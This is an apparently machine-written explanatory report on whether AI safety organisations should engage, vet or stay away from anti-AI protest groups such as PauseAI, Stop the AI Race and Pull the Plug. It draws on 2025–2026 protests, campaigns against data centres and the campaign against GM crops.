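# Should AI Alignment Organisations Engage Anti-AI Protest Groups? How to Choose Between Outreach and Abstention

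## Who are the anti-AI protest groups, and what can a safety organisation do about them?

Anti-AI protest groups publicly oppose artificial intelligence, the companies that make it, or the data centres that run it. Some members fear for their jobs, some for their water supply, and some for the survival of humanity. AI safety organisations exist mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, through research, policy work or advocacy. The oldest date from the early 2000s, long before the first protests against chatbots. Most have preferred an inside route, seeking change through expert advice, research and contact with officials and AI companies instead of public pressure.

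As protests spread in 2025 and 2026, safety organisations had to choose between outreach and abstention. Outreach is any deliberate approach to a protest group, from a private conversation to a joint campaign. Abstention is a decision, announced or not, not to approach or support a group. People who favour outreach argue that the protesters are numerous and, like safety organisations, want governments to restrain AI companies. People who favour abstention reply that the protesters often want different things for different reasons, and that an organisation can quickly lose a reputation for expertise that took years to build.

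### The safety organisations

Safety organisations worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They work on it in different ways, and the case for talking to protesters may differ for each.

Technical research groups study the AI systems themselves. Redwood Research develops methods for keeping control of a system that may be working against its users, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and METR measures how long a task a model can finish on its own. Technical groups that work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, are alignment organisations in the narrow sense. Much of this research is easier with access to unreleased models or the people who built them, and AI companies decide who gets that access. A technical group could therefore lose access if a company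 comes to see it as an opponent. These groups also tend to have no press officer and no experience of dealing with crowds.

Policy institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, write for officials and legislators. They need whichever party is in power to listen to them, so a partisan ally harms them more than it would harm a laboratory.

Public advocates address voters and the press. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. ControlAI lobbies members of parliament and runs public campaigns. These organisations already do much of what protesters do, apart from holding street demonstrations.

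Funders pay for all of this, and the best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A funder seldom has to decide whether to join a protest, but journalists and opponents read its list of grants, and one grant to a protest group can affect how they see every other organisation it funds.

Organisations also move between these kinds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did technical research for about two decades before turning to public advocacy. The safety teams inside AI companies do a large share of the world's alignment research, but their employers exist to build and sell AI, so they are not safety organisations in the sense used here. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An alignment researcher may therefore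 have colleagues, or a former employer, at a company that protesters target.

### What the protesters object to

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. It grouped the challengers into affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and labour collectives, and regulators. They contested a system's decisions, its design, the setting in which it was used, the practices of the institution behind it, or its effects on the environment. None of the study's categories explicitly covers a future catastrophe. The researchers chose cases for variety and depth, so the study cannot show how common each kind of protest is.

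Sorting the groups by their main grievance is more useful to a safety organisation, because the grievance indicates what would satisfy a group and end its protests.

Artists object to companies copying their work or their voices without permission. In the summer of 2025, voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City after the national electoral institute used a dead actor's voice without permission or credit. They backed proposed rules that would require consent, credit and royalties for any use of a performer's voice, a demand that a company can meet by paying.

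Workers in other trades fear replacement more than copying, though those in the entertainment industry fear both. When the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike in 2023, one of its demands was a contract that would stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Pi and colleagues observed that unions and professional bodies often act before any harm has occurred, to defend the standards of their trade. In that respect they resemble safety organisations more than individuals who sue after being harmed do.

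The fastest-growing campaigns oppose data centres, the large buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. In New York, campaigners asked for a moratorium (a legal halt, usually temporary) on building new ones, citing concerns about electricity prices and water. Waging Nonviolence (2026) reported that the state legislature had passed the measure by June 2026. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) linked to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of a statewide halt to new "hyperscale" centres, the largest type. The campaigners' objections would apply equally to data centres that ran only harmless software.

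Protests by and about children are harder to attribute to a single campaign. The clearest success came in 2020, when British students protested in the streets against an algorithm the authorities had used to assign A-level grades, the school-leaving results that decide university places. The authorities dropped the algorithm, and Pi and colleagues cite the episode as a case of successful grassroots pressure. The algorithm had little in common with a chatbot, and the students' demand was about fairness. Schoolchildren also appear alongside artists and housing campaigners among the British activists in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in October 2026.

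Other groups object to AI companies' power. Irreplaceable, an American non-profit, began work in August 2026 with founders from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. On 20 October it held a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), the marchers wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it. One placard read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

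The last kind of protester thinks AI may kill everyone. PauseAI, their best-known group, wants a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) until effective regulation is in place. Stop the AI Race, a newer campaign, wants a treaty between the United States and China.

### Safety protest groups, between the two sides

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are safety protest groups, meaning protest groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from future AI. They meet both definitions given at the start, since they exist to reduce severe risks and do so through street protest. Laiba Rehman, the volunteer at the centre of Huck's article, put an astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Many employees of safety organisations would recognise her fear, though not her timeline. She writes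 about AI safety, has handed out leaflets, and helped to organise an emergency protest after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

The reasoning behind their demands can also resemble a policy institute's. On 14 November 2026, days before a meeting between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Stop the AI Race gathered about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, told them he feared that American and Chinese companies would soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill them all, himself included. The protesters asked for a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, reports that one protester, a former software engineer, said a treaty was needed because OpenAI would take the lead if Anthropic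 alone slowed down, and China would if the United States alone did. This is the standard account of a race that no competitor can quit unilaterally, and most AI governance researchers would accept it, whatever they think of the proposed treaty.

Observers easily confuse Stop the AI Race with Stop AI, an older San Francisco group. The November march made one demand of two governments. Stop AI's 2025 call to protest listed the threat to jobs before the threat to lives. The group asked the American government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence, and ban the technology permanently. A safety organisation might support the treaty and reject the closures, or think both unwise, but either way it would need to know which group it was contacting.

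Mixed lists are even more common when safety protesters join events organised by others. At Irreplaceable's rally in San Francisco, signs about water hung beside signs about unelected companies, and one of the speakers was Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race. Event listings can also mix causes. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a notice in a French calendar of activist events, announced a march from the American embassy towards the Chinese one on the same November day, organised with Stop the AI Race and Pause IA. The march's only demand was an agreement between Trump and Xi to end the AI arms race, but the calendar filed it under ecology and under surveillance and civil liberties.

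### The size of the movement in late 2026

The crowds outside AI companies are small. In San Francisco, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, hundreds marched in July. About two dozen people came to a rally outside a large software conference on 17 September, described in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). KQED counted about two dozen again at Irreplaceable's rally in October, and some 150 people came in November. Irreplaceable's rally was part of a national walkout in 50 locations, but if the others were about the same size, the whole walkout drew little more than a thousand people. Small groups can still get attention by other means. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August.

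The campaigns against data centres are much larger. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that its next count was 843, with groups in every state but Hawaii. If the counts are comparable, the number of groups doubled in one quarter and barely changed in the next. The value of the projects that opponents blocked or delayed fell from about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $68 billion in the second. These figures need some care because Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk to data-centre projects, and its totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. The group counts also don't measure how many people are involved, though one petition against a project in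 Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

Votes and local laws are firmer evidence. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. In California alone, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026). Some places acted before a developer approached them. Data Center Watch lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, which halted data centres until 2031, citing its water supply.

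*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported, using figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia, that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by the day after the 3 November midterm elections, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so it does not follow that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. It is less certain how much the issue affects which candidates win. In August, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described a changed electoral landscape, with Trump defending the industry. A month later, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

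Polls show that most Americans do not want a data centre nearby, though estimates of the majority's size vary. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, put opposition above 70% and listed power bills, land, water and the threat to jobs among the reasons. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure. Both figures measure opposition to a local building rather than worry about AI in general, let alone about extinction. A safety organisation that read them as support for its own cause would be counting people who may not share its concerns.

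Opposition to data centres may be about more than the buildings themselves. Only 8% of the Americans who say they oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in June, so most opponents are not objecting to noise they can hear. Some may expect higher electricity bills, which also affect people far from the site, and others may oppose data centres because they object to AI itself. This figure doesn't distinguish between these motives. It is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of all Americans who live near a data centre, which may be just as small.

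Marches by protesters who share a safety organisation's concerns about AI draw hundreds of people, while the movement that wins votes is mostly about electricity, water and land.

### The ladder of options

"Engaging with protesters" can mean anything from reading a newsletter to paying someone's salary. The table lists the options from least to most involved. Its last column shows who decides what the public hears, which is often what an organisation's staff and board worry about most.

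| Option | What the organisation does | Who controls the message |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly distancing itself | States openly that it does not support the group or its methods | The organisation |
| Ignoring | Takes no notice and gathers no information | The group |
| Watching | Follows the group's aims, conduct, leaders, funders and allies without contact | The group |
| Private contact | Talks to organisers without publicity or promises | Each side, for itself |
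| Supplying facts or speakers | Briefs the group, corrects a leaflet, or sends an expert to inform its members | The organisation supplies the facts, and the group decides how to use them |
| Appearing at an event | Sends a representative to speak in its own name at a protest the group runs | The organisation controls its speech but not the placards behind it |
| Joint event, separate demands | Helps to plan and run a protest at which each partner keeps its own demands | The partners share the stage, and reporters choose whom to quote |
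| Joint demand | Signs a single text with the group | Both, by compromise |
| Funding | Pays for the group's staff, travel or campaigns | The group, though critics will hold the funder responsible |
| Founding a group | Creates a new protest group and recruits its first leaders | The organisation at first, and later the members |

The first three options are forms of abstention and the rest are forms of outreach. A careful organisation would also watch the groups before trying anything more ambitious, so watching doesn't commit it to staying away. Groups that hold a joint event or make a joint demand form a coalition, which means they act together while each keeps its own aims. Blair's speech at the Irreplaceable rally is an example of appearing at an event. The Paris march, which had several organisers and made one request to two presidents, is an example of a joint demand.

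The order is rough. Funding can be kept quieter than a speech, but it is harder to explain when it comes out later. Distancing is at the opposite end from founding a group, yet it is a public act that attracts news coverage and makes enemies, and an organisation that has never had any link with a group may draw attention to the group by disowning it. Some steps are also easier to reverse than others, because an organisation can end a private conversation, but its signature on a joint demand stays on the record even after the partner changes its leaders or its position.

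A policy institute might brief campaigners in Arkansas on how much electricity a data centre uses without endorsing a ban lasting until 2031. The same briefing from a funder with a grant to offer could look quite different. A technical research group might agree with nearly everything PauseAI believes about the danger and still refuse to share a platform with it, because the companies PauseAI protests against also provide the models the research group studies. An advocacy organisation with no such ties could appear at the rally and find the demand for a treaty too timid. The right level of engagement therefore depends on both the organisation and the protest group.

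## What should be found out about a protest group before contacting it?

Scouting means finding out a group's aims, conduct, leaders, funders and allies before deciding whether to contact it. It comes first because any contact can become public. An organiser who gets an email from a well-known institute can post a screenshot or tell a reporter, and the institute can't undo that if it later decides not to work with the group.

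In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced a new head of public engagement in a press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. According to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published that November by the AI newsletter Transformer, the two soon parted ways after it emerged that Sherman, a journalist and podcast host, had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. He had said this before the announcement, so a search of his earlier statements might have found it.

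Checking a group's background will not reveal every risk. Transformer also reports that in 2024 PauseAI organised a protest with a man whom Stop AI, the more radical San Francisco group, accused a year later of threatening AI companies. A background check in 2024 could not have found the alleged threats, because they came later. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began.

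### What to establish

| What to find out | Why it matters | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated demands, and what members want | Leaders write the demands, but members decide whether to keep turning up for them | Petitions and leaflets from different months, and members' own answers |
| Rules on law-breaking and violence | Reporters will ask a partner about every arrest and threat | A written code, court records, and what leaders did after a breach |
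| Leaders and funders | Either can change what the group asks for | Company and charity registers, accounts, lists of grants |
| Party ties | A policy institute needs a hearing from whichever party governs | Endorsements, donations, leaders' previous jobs |
| Accuracy of factual claims | A partner's errors damage an organisation whose main asset is expertise | A sample of claims checked against original sources, and any corrections |
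| Attitude to existential risk and to safety organisations | A hostile group may publish an approach in order to mock it | Speeches, posts, and behaviour at safety researchers' events |
| Present allies | They will probably be at the next event too | Lists of organisers and supporters |
| Ability to keep an agreement | In a loose group, nobody may have the authority to make one | Former partners' experience, or a small trial |

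Few groups publish all of this, and some of the answers are easy to misread. For example, Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, warned that PauseAI's name might mislead people, because the group supports members whose positions range from stricter regulation to a complete stop. Members' reasons differ as well. Some members of PauseAI US fear extinction, while others are artists angry about copyright or actors who want control over digital copies of themselves. A safety organisation might fully agree with a demand for a pause and still lose many of its allies once a government had settled the copyright question.

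Whether a group breaks the law and whether it is violent are separate questions. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the imprisonment of Wynd Kaufmyn for taking part in a protest that Khan describes as non-violent. An organisation may be willing to work with people who sit in a doorway until the police remove them, but not with anyone who makes threats. Stop AI's record includes both kinds of incident. Police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. Whoever researches the group should record that response as well as the incident, since it is the best available evidence of what the leaders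 do when a member breaks the rules.

A protest group may fear extinction from AI and still be hostile to others who share that fear. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, and called the speaker a murderer. Two months later a protester shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has spent years warning about the same dangers.

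Movements that call themselves leaderless need a closer look. A former spokesperson for the climate movement Extinction Rebellion told Human Progress, a website that disputes gloomy accounts of the environment, that a small group at the top set the movement's demands and one person largely controlled its money. The speaker had become a critic of the movement, so the account should be treated with caution, but outsiders could hardly have known about the kind of control it describes.

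PauseAI is more open, and publishes an outline of its legal entities, national groups and volunteer teams. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, put the British chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year and said the money had so far come from PauseAI Global, the international body. However, a PauseAI page inviting partnerships describes the organisation as "100% Volunteer-Run", while Miller, who directs the British chapter, mentions staff costs. The page is probably out of date, but anyone who read only that page would misunderstand the organisation's finances.

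Crowd sizes are a useful test of a group's accuracy, because several people usually count the same march. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past AI companies' offices in London. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an account by one of its media volunteers, reported "thousands" of marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at about 300 and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report, put the number at a couple of hundred.

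Miller's figure was also about 300, so PauseAI UK passes that test. Its use of the figure is more doubtful. Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling roughly every seven months, but a reader replied that about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug, and thought the doubling was hard to see without them.

### Methods, from reading to a joint task

Reading is the easiest method, and the group will never know about it. The sources include the group's website and its archived versions, official registers, and the event pages where organisers list their allies. An afternoon of reading is enough to rule out some groups.

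The next thing to check is past coverage, much of which other people have already collected. In July 2025, Shu started a survey of demonstrations, intended to be monthly, for policymakers, journalists, historians and protesters. The first issue covered nine campaigns and protests, nearly all from the previous seven weeks. For most of them, Shu gave the date, place, organiser and slogan, then explained what had prompted the protest and what else the organiser did. This background is the useful part for anyone researching a group. Three of the nine concerned technology companies' work for Israel. Another, outside the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was mainly about his support for a federal budget bill, with data centres and jobs as minor themes. Someone who read only the headlines could have mistaken all four for protests against AI.

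Shu also gave a reason to start this research early. The survey estimated about a one in three chance that, within two years, some event would make millions of people angry enough to join protests against AI. Shu thought the cause was more likely to be mass replacement of workers, or perhaps a bungled government surveillance scheme, than existential risk. The people who were already organised would then steer the anger, so it was worth knowing in advance who they were and what they wanted. A safety organisation that waited for such an event before reading about them would have to choose partners in a hurry.

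A survey like this goes out of date quickly. Shu's first issue appeared before Pull the Plug existed, and more than a year before Irreplaceable's walkout. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) covers newer groups. It is a digest in which academics link to strikes, lawsuits, boycotts and demonstrations. Its compilers plainly sympathise with the protesters, so it is more useful for finding groups than for vetting them.

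Attending an open event shows things that a website doesn't, such as which speakers get applause and whether stewards enforce the rules. Such events are usually easy to attend. Shu's survey listed the days and times of Stop AI's weekly meetings in two bars, in San Francisco and Berkeley. In December 2026 Pull The Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, advertised an evening of placard-making in London with food provided. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post from the summer of 2026, invited even employees of the targeted companies to a legal march in the San Francisco area with a police escort. But someone may recognise or photograph a visitor from a safety organisation, so attending, unlike reading a website, can reveal the organisation's interest in the group.

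Hardly anyone except former partners knows whether a group keeps its promises. Questions to them should be specific, such as whether the group stuck to the agreed text and whether it warned its partner before changing the route or the speakers. It helps to talk both to a partner who has just declared a joint event a success and to one who left after a quarrel, because each has some stake in the answer.

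Talking to the organisers is already a form of outreach, the private contact step on the ladder of options. It is also the quickest way to learn who makes the group's decisions and who funds it. If the conversation goes well, a small joint task, such as correcting the figures in a leaflet or planning one public talk, will test the group's reliability better than more questions would. If the group ignores the corrections or announces a partnership that nobody agreed to, the organisation will have found this out while little is at stake.

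PauseAI's own project for finding partners goes through these stages much faster. Volunteers with less than an hour to spare suggest unions, environmental groups or artists' coalitions that might support a pause. Those with two or three hours write to any group that seems likely to be interested, using personal connections where they have them, and log each contact on a shared form. Others decide what to ask for, such as a signature on a letter or company at a meeting with a politician. None of these tasks involves checking a group before writing to it. That may be reasonable for a volunteer movement that wants many allies soon and loses little when a union says no, but a policy institute has more to lose from writing to the wrong group. Any organisation would benefit from a similar shared form, which keeps two colleagues from approaching the same union with different requests.

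### Costs, and the rule of identifying oneself

Researching a group takes time, and staff can always find more to look up, so the effort should match what the organisation plans to do. Answering a group's question about electricity use may need an hour's reading, whereas a grant calls for reviewing the group's accounts, checking its references and meeting with it.

Protesters may also mistake an observer for a spy. British activists have particular reason to worry about this, because undercover police officers spent decades inside protest groups there, and some deceived women into relationships. A public inquiry into the infiltration opened in 2015. Members who already suspect that safety organisations are too close to AI companies would see an unannounced observer as proof.

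Anyone who speaks to members, joins a meeting or enters a group's online channels should always give their real name and employer and say why they have come. Reading a public website or watching a march from the pavement needs no announcement. The form on Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* has an optional box for the visitor's organisation, and anyone researching the group should fill it in. Disclosure lets people decide what to tell the visitor. It also protects the organisation, which can later mention what it learned without having to explain how. Organisers will be more guarded with a visitor who has named an employer, but old speeches and former partners can provide some of what they hold back.

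Records need similar care. Keeping a file on a group's leaders and policies is ordinary research, but British data protection law treats the political opinions of named members as especially sensitive. Publishing a list of groups adds further risk, particularly where governments punish protest. The makers of the AI Resist List, a public database of opposition to the AI industry, contacted every initiative before publication and reviewed the descriptions for safety. Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, reports that they included nobody without consent, apart from one person whom they couldn't reach and whose case a lawsuit had already documented. Private notes don't require that much, but these precautions make sense for anything a scout intends to circulate.

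An observer can also easily mistake the views of whoever has the megaphone for those of the whole crowd. At the February march, Transformer's reporter heard chants about jobs, data and children. Away from the chanting, a musician proposed licences for legitimate uses of AI, and a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that present models could do anything catastrophic but still worried about extinction. The reporter had expected everyone to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the people asked hadn't followed it. A scout could reduce this error by speaking to every twentieth person who walks past, regardless of their placard.

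### Who was behind Pull the Plug?

In early 2026 the organiser of PauseAI UK told readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, about the coming march with Pull the Plug. The organiser vouched for the people running the new group, calling them sincere and good to work with. A reader asked who was behind the group, since this wasn't on its website.

The website still has little information about who founded the group. In December the home page credited its creation to a "small group of ordinary people" concerned about AI's effect on industries, communities and the environment. Transformer's report on the march named two people who had set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. A search for Lurken's name also finds Ecohustler's *Frieda Lurken*, a short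 undated profile that confirms her connection to Extinction Rebellion and links her to two other campaigns, Defend Our Juries and Heat Strike.

"Ordinary people" is a defensible description of Pull the Plug, but it leaves out whether the group would break the law, which a cautious partner would most want to know. Pull the Plug's description of itself as non-violent doesn't settle this. Extinction Rebellion also calls itself non-violent, yet it is famous for blocking roads and bridges, and many of its supporters have chosen to be arrested. The Contentious Politics of AI Network noted one early action, in which Pull the Plug put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest against AI in warfare.

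Sharing a founder doesn't make one group a front for another, and the evidence from February was thin. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer joined that month's march and found its message close to the movement's own three demands, one of which is for citizens' assemblies. By December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug were marching together. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, named both as organisers of a London march on 5 December. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report in Telugu, listed them only as participants, and Pull the Plug said in its own invitation that it would lead the march. The two groups are connected, but the terms of the connection are unclear.

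The demands were easier to establish. Pull the Plug wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions, and to carry out those decisions. It promised to hold an assembly itself if ministers refused. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the February coalition's statement included both this demand and a call for a global pause in frontier research. The two demands are quite different, since an assembly is a procedure that might or might not lead to a pause.

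Pull The Plug's record on existential risk is mixed. Lurken told Transformer that both people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had good points, and described future dangers as less likely but very serious. An unofficial copy of what looks like earlier Pull The Plug website text mentions experts who fear that AI will go rogue. The December invitation doesn't mention extinction. It lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised people, and offers marchers a choice of blocs, including climate, anti-racist and trade union. One invitation isn't enough to conclude that the group has dropped the subject, but a safety organisation should ask.

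The invitation also claims that the promised jobs and growth have not appeared and that people have seen "only" harms. This goes further than the economic evidence. Building data centres, for example, has added modestly to American output. An organisation with a reputation for careful analysis might join the march, but it would not want to endorse that claim.

Pull the Plug's allies in February included PauseAI; Assemble, which ran the discussion after the march; Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on technology companies to pay for mental health programmes; and Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against British data centres on the same weekend. None of these is a political party, and nothing in the public sources ties Pull the Plug to one. But in a profile on the group's *About Us* page, one team member looks forward to a "post capitalist world", which might worry an institute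 with Conservative contacts.

The same page leaves out a lot. It introduces five people by first name, with cartoon portraits. One is Harry, who works on media and may be Atkinson. Lurken is not listed; she may have left or may simply have no staff role. The group's fundraiser mentions income from members, foundations and individuals, but names no foundation and gives no sum. It is also unclear who can make an agreement on the group's behalf. The best evidence that the group keeps agreements is Miller's verdict that the February march was a great success of coalition building, but Miller helped to organise the march.

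PauseAI UK could accept these gaps because it had promised little. It ran its own sign-up page for the march and kept its own demands. A funder would need far more information, starting with Pull the Plug's accounts and the names of the people legally responsible for its money, and would have to ask the group for these directly.

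## What could a safety organisation gain from outreach?

The gaps in a group's record matter more or less depending on what a safety organisation hopes to gain from working with it. Celia Ford's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026) argues at length for outreach, drawing mainly on three organisers. Alexander McCoy leads work with the political left at Humans First, an advocacy group. John Sherman, who parted ways with the Center for AI Safety over the remark about burning down labs, runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains extinction risk to people outside the field. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains video-makers to cover AI safety. All three work on outreach, so they know it first-hand but also have a stake in its value.

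Their case combines four arguments that are better considered separately. Protesters might give safety organisations political power that experts lack. A safety organisation that takes part might influence the protesters' demands. People who come to a protest over jobs or electricity bills might come to worry about severe risks. And researchers might learn from people whose experience of AI differs from their own. Ford adds that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

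### Organised voters against industry money

McCoy starts from the fact that the AI industry can outspend almost anyone who wants to regulate it. Leading the Future, for example, is a network of super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Venture capitalists and AI executives back the network, which has reported raising more than $75 million and claims a total of $140 million. McCoy doubts that safety organisations can overcome this spending by persuasion, and thinks they need allies whose members can vote politicians out. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, takes a similar view. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, Kak argued that work on government policy would fail "unless power is built from below".

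Even with the imbalance of money, the argument works only if experts can't win alone, organised voters can, and protest groups will mobilise those voters for something a safety organisation wants.

Experts working alone have a mixed record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this approach with a transparency scheme in President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. But the approach has kept producing laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur who wants to mobilise the public, lists three American states with transparency rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed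 in July 2026 with a requirement for yearly independent audits. At the time, marches on AI companies were drawing hundreds of people at most.

Voters' ability to outweigh money seems to depend on how visible an issue is. The entrepreneur cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on government policy. The post's explanation is that lobbyists have the most influence while an issue stays technical, and lose it once the issue comes up in council meetings and elections. That would explain why local opponents of data centres have won nearly every ballot measure on them, but it doesn't easily explain why years of large marches for gun control have produced little federal legislation.

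In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a heavy defeat for the industry. The post attributes this to a bipartisan revolt, and many of the ban's opponents already held office. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had written to Congress against it, as had 17 Republican governors, and all of them stood to lose authority. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who led the effort to remove the ban, talked about protecting children and creative artists. Safety organisations also lobbied against it, but their contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban, since those who could see it would fail had little reason to vote for it.

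Street protest is very unlikely to have decided the vote. Weeks earlier, Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, had asked in the Waging Nonviolence article *Where is the AI safety movement?* why there was no mass movement on AI. The Senate vote is good evidence that a broad alliance can beat the industry, but weak evidence that it has to include protesters. Nor has the victory been secure, since in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

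The Future of Life Institute has tried to assemble a similarly broad alliance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration of priorities for AI policy, including "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, said AI was the only issue on which former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

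The declaration's visible result so far is its list of signatories. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported no law or change in company policy resulting from it, and noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears. Such general principles are easy to sign, and the alliance will face a harder test when a bill reaches Congress that helps some signatories and hurts others. Still, the declaration suggests that a safety organisation can find partners with members and votes without working with protest groups. A union also has officers, accounts and someone with the authority to make a deal, which many protest groups lack.

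### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Supporters of the power argument can cite the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, which stopped a technology that rich companies were selling. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their products in 1998, starting with the British chain Iceland. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which created a de facto moratorium in Europe.

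The campaigners managed this without enormous crowds. Some dressed as superheroes and got into the headquarters of Monsanto, the best-known GM company, and others destroyed test crops at night. Their allies included consumer groups, farmers and churches. On this evidence, the small size of today's marches on AI companies doesn't rule out success.

The campaigners were also lucky. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though unrelated to GM crops, made people uneasy about what scientists were doing to animals and food just as the crops arrived. Green parties were also part of several governments. Shoppers could easily give up GM food because it offered them almost no benefit, whereas many people would miss their chatbots.

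The comparison is weakest on what a single country can achieve. A government that kept GM crops out of its fields gave its voters most of what they wanted, but one that bans the training of powerful AI models still faces models trained elsewhere, and its own AI companies may move. The AI industry also spends more on politics than the GM companies did. American biotechnology firms spent a little over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future claims to have raised about as much in its first year.

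The precedent fits data centres much better, because a county can refuse a building on its own authority, just as a European government could refuse a crop. But refusing the building may not reduce any severe risk.

The campaign against GM crops won even though later scientific reviews found no sign that the approved crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones. A movement's power to stop a technology may therefore have little to do with how dangerous the technology is. A safety organisation that helps to build such a movement can't assume that the movement will choose the right target.

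### A say in the demands

Even where protest works, a safety organisation may not need to take part to benefit. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a division of labour in which the public makes an issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. On that view, a policy institute should welcome the protests without joining them, and could contribute by having a good bill ready when legislators look for one.

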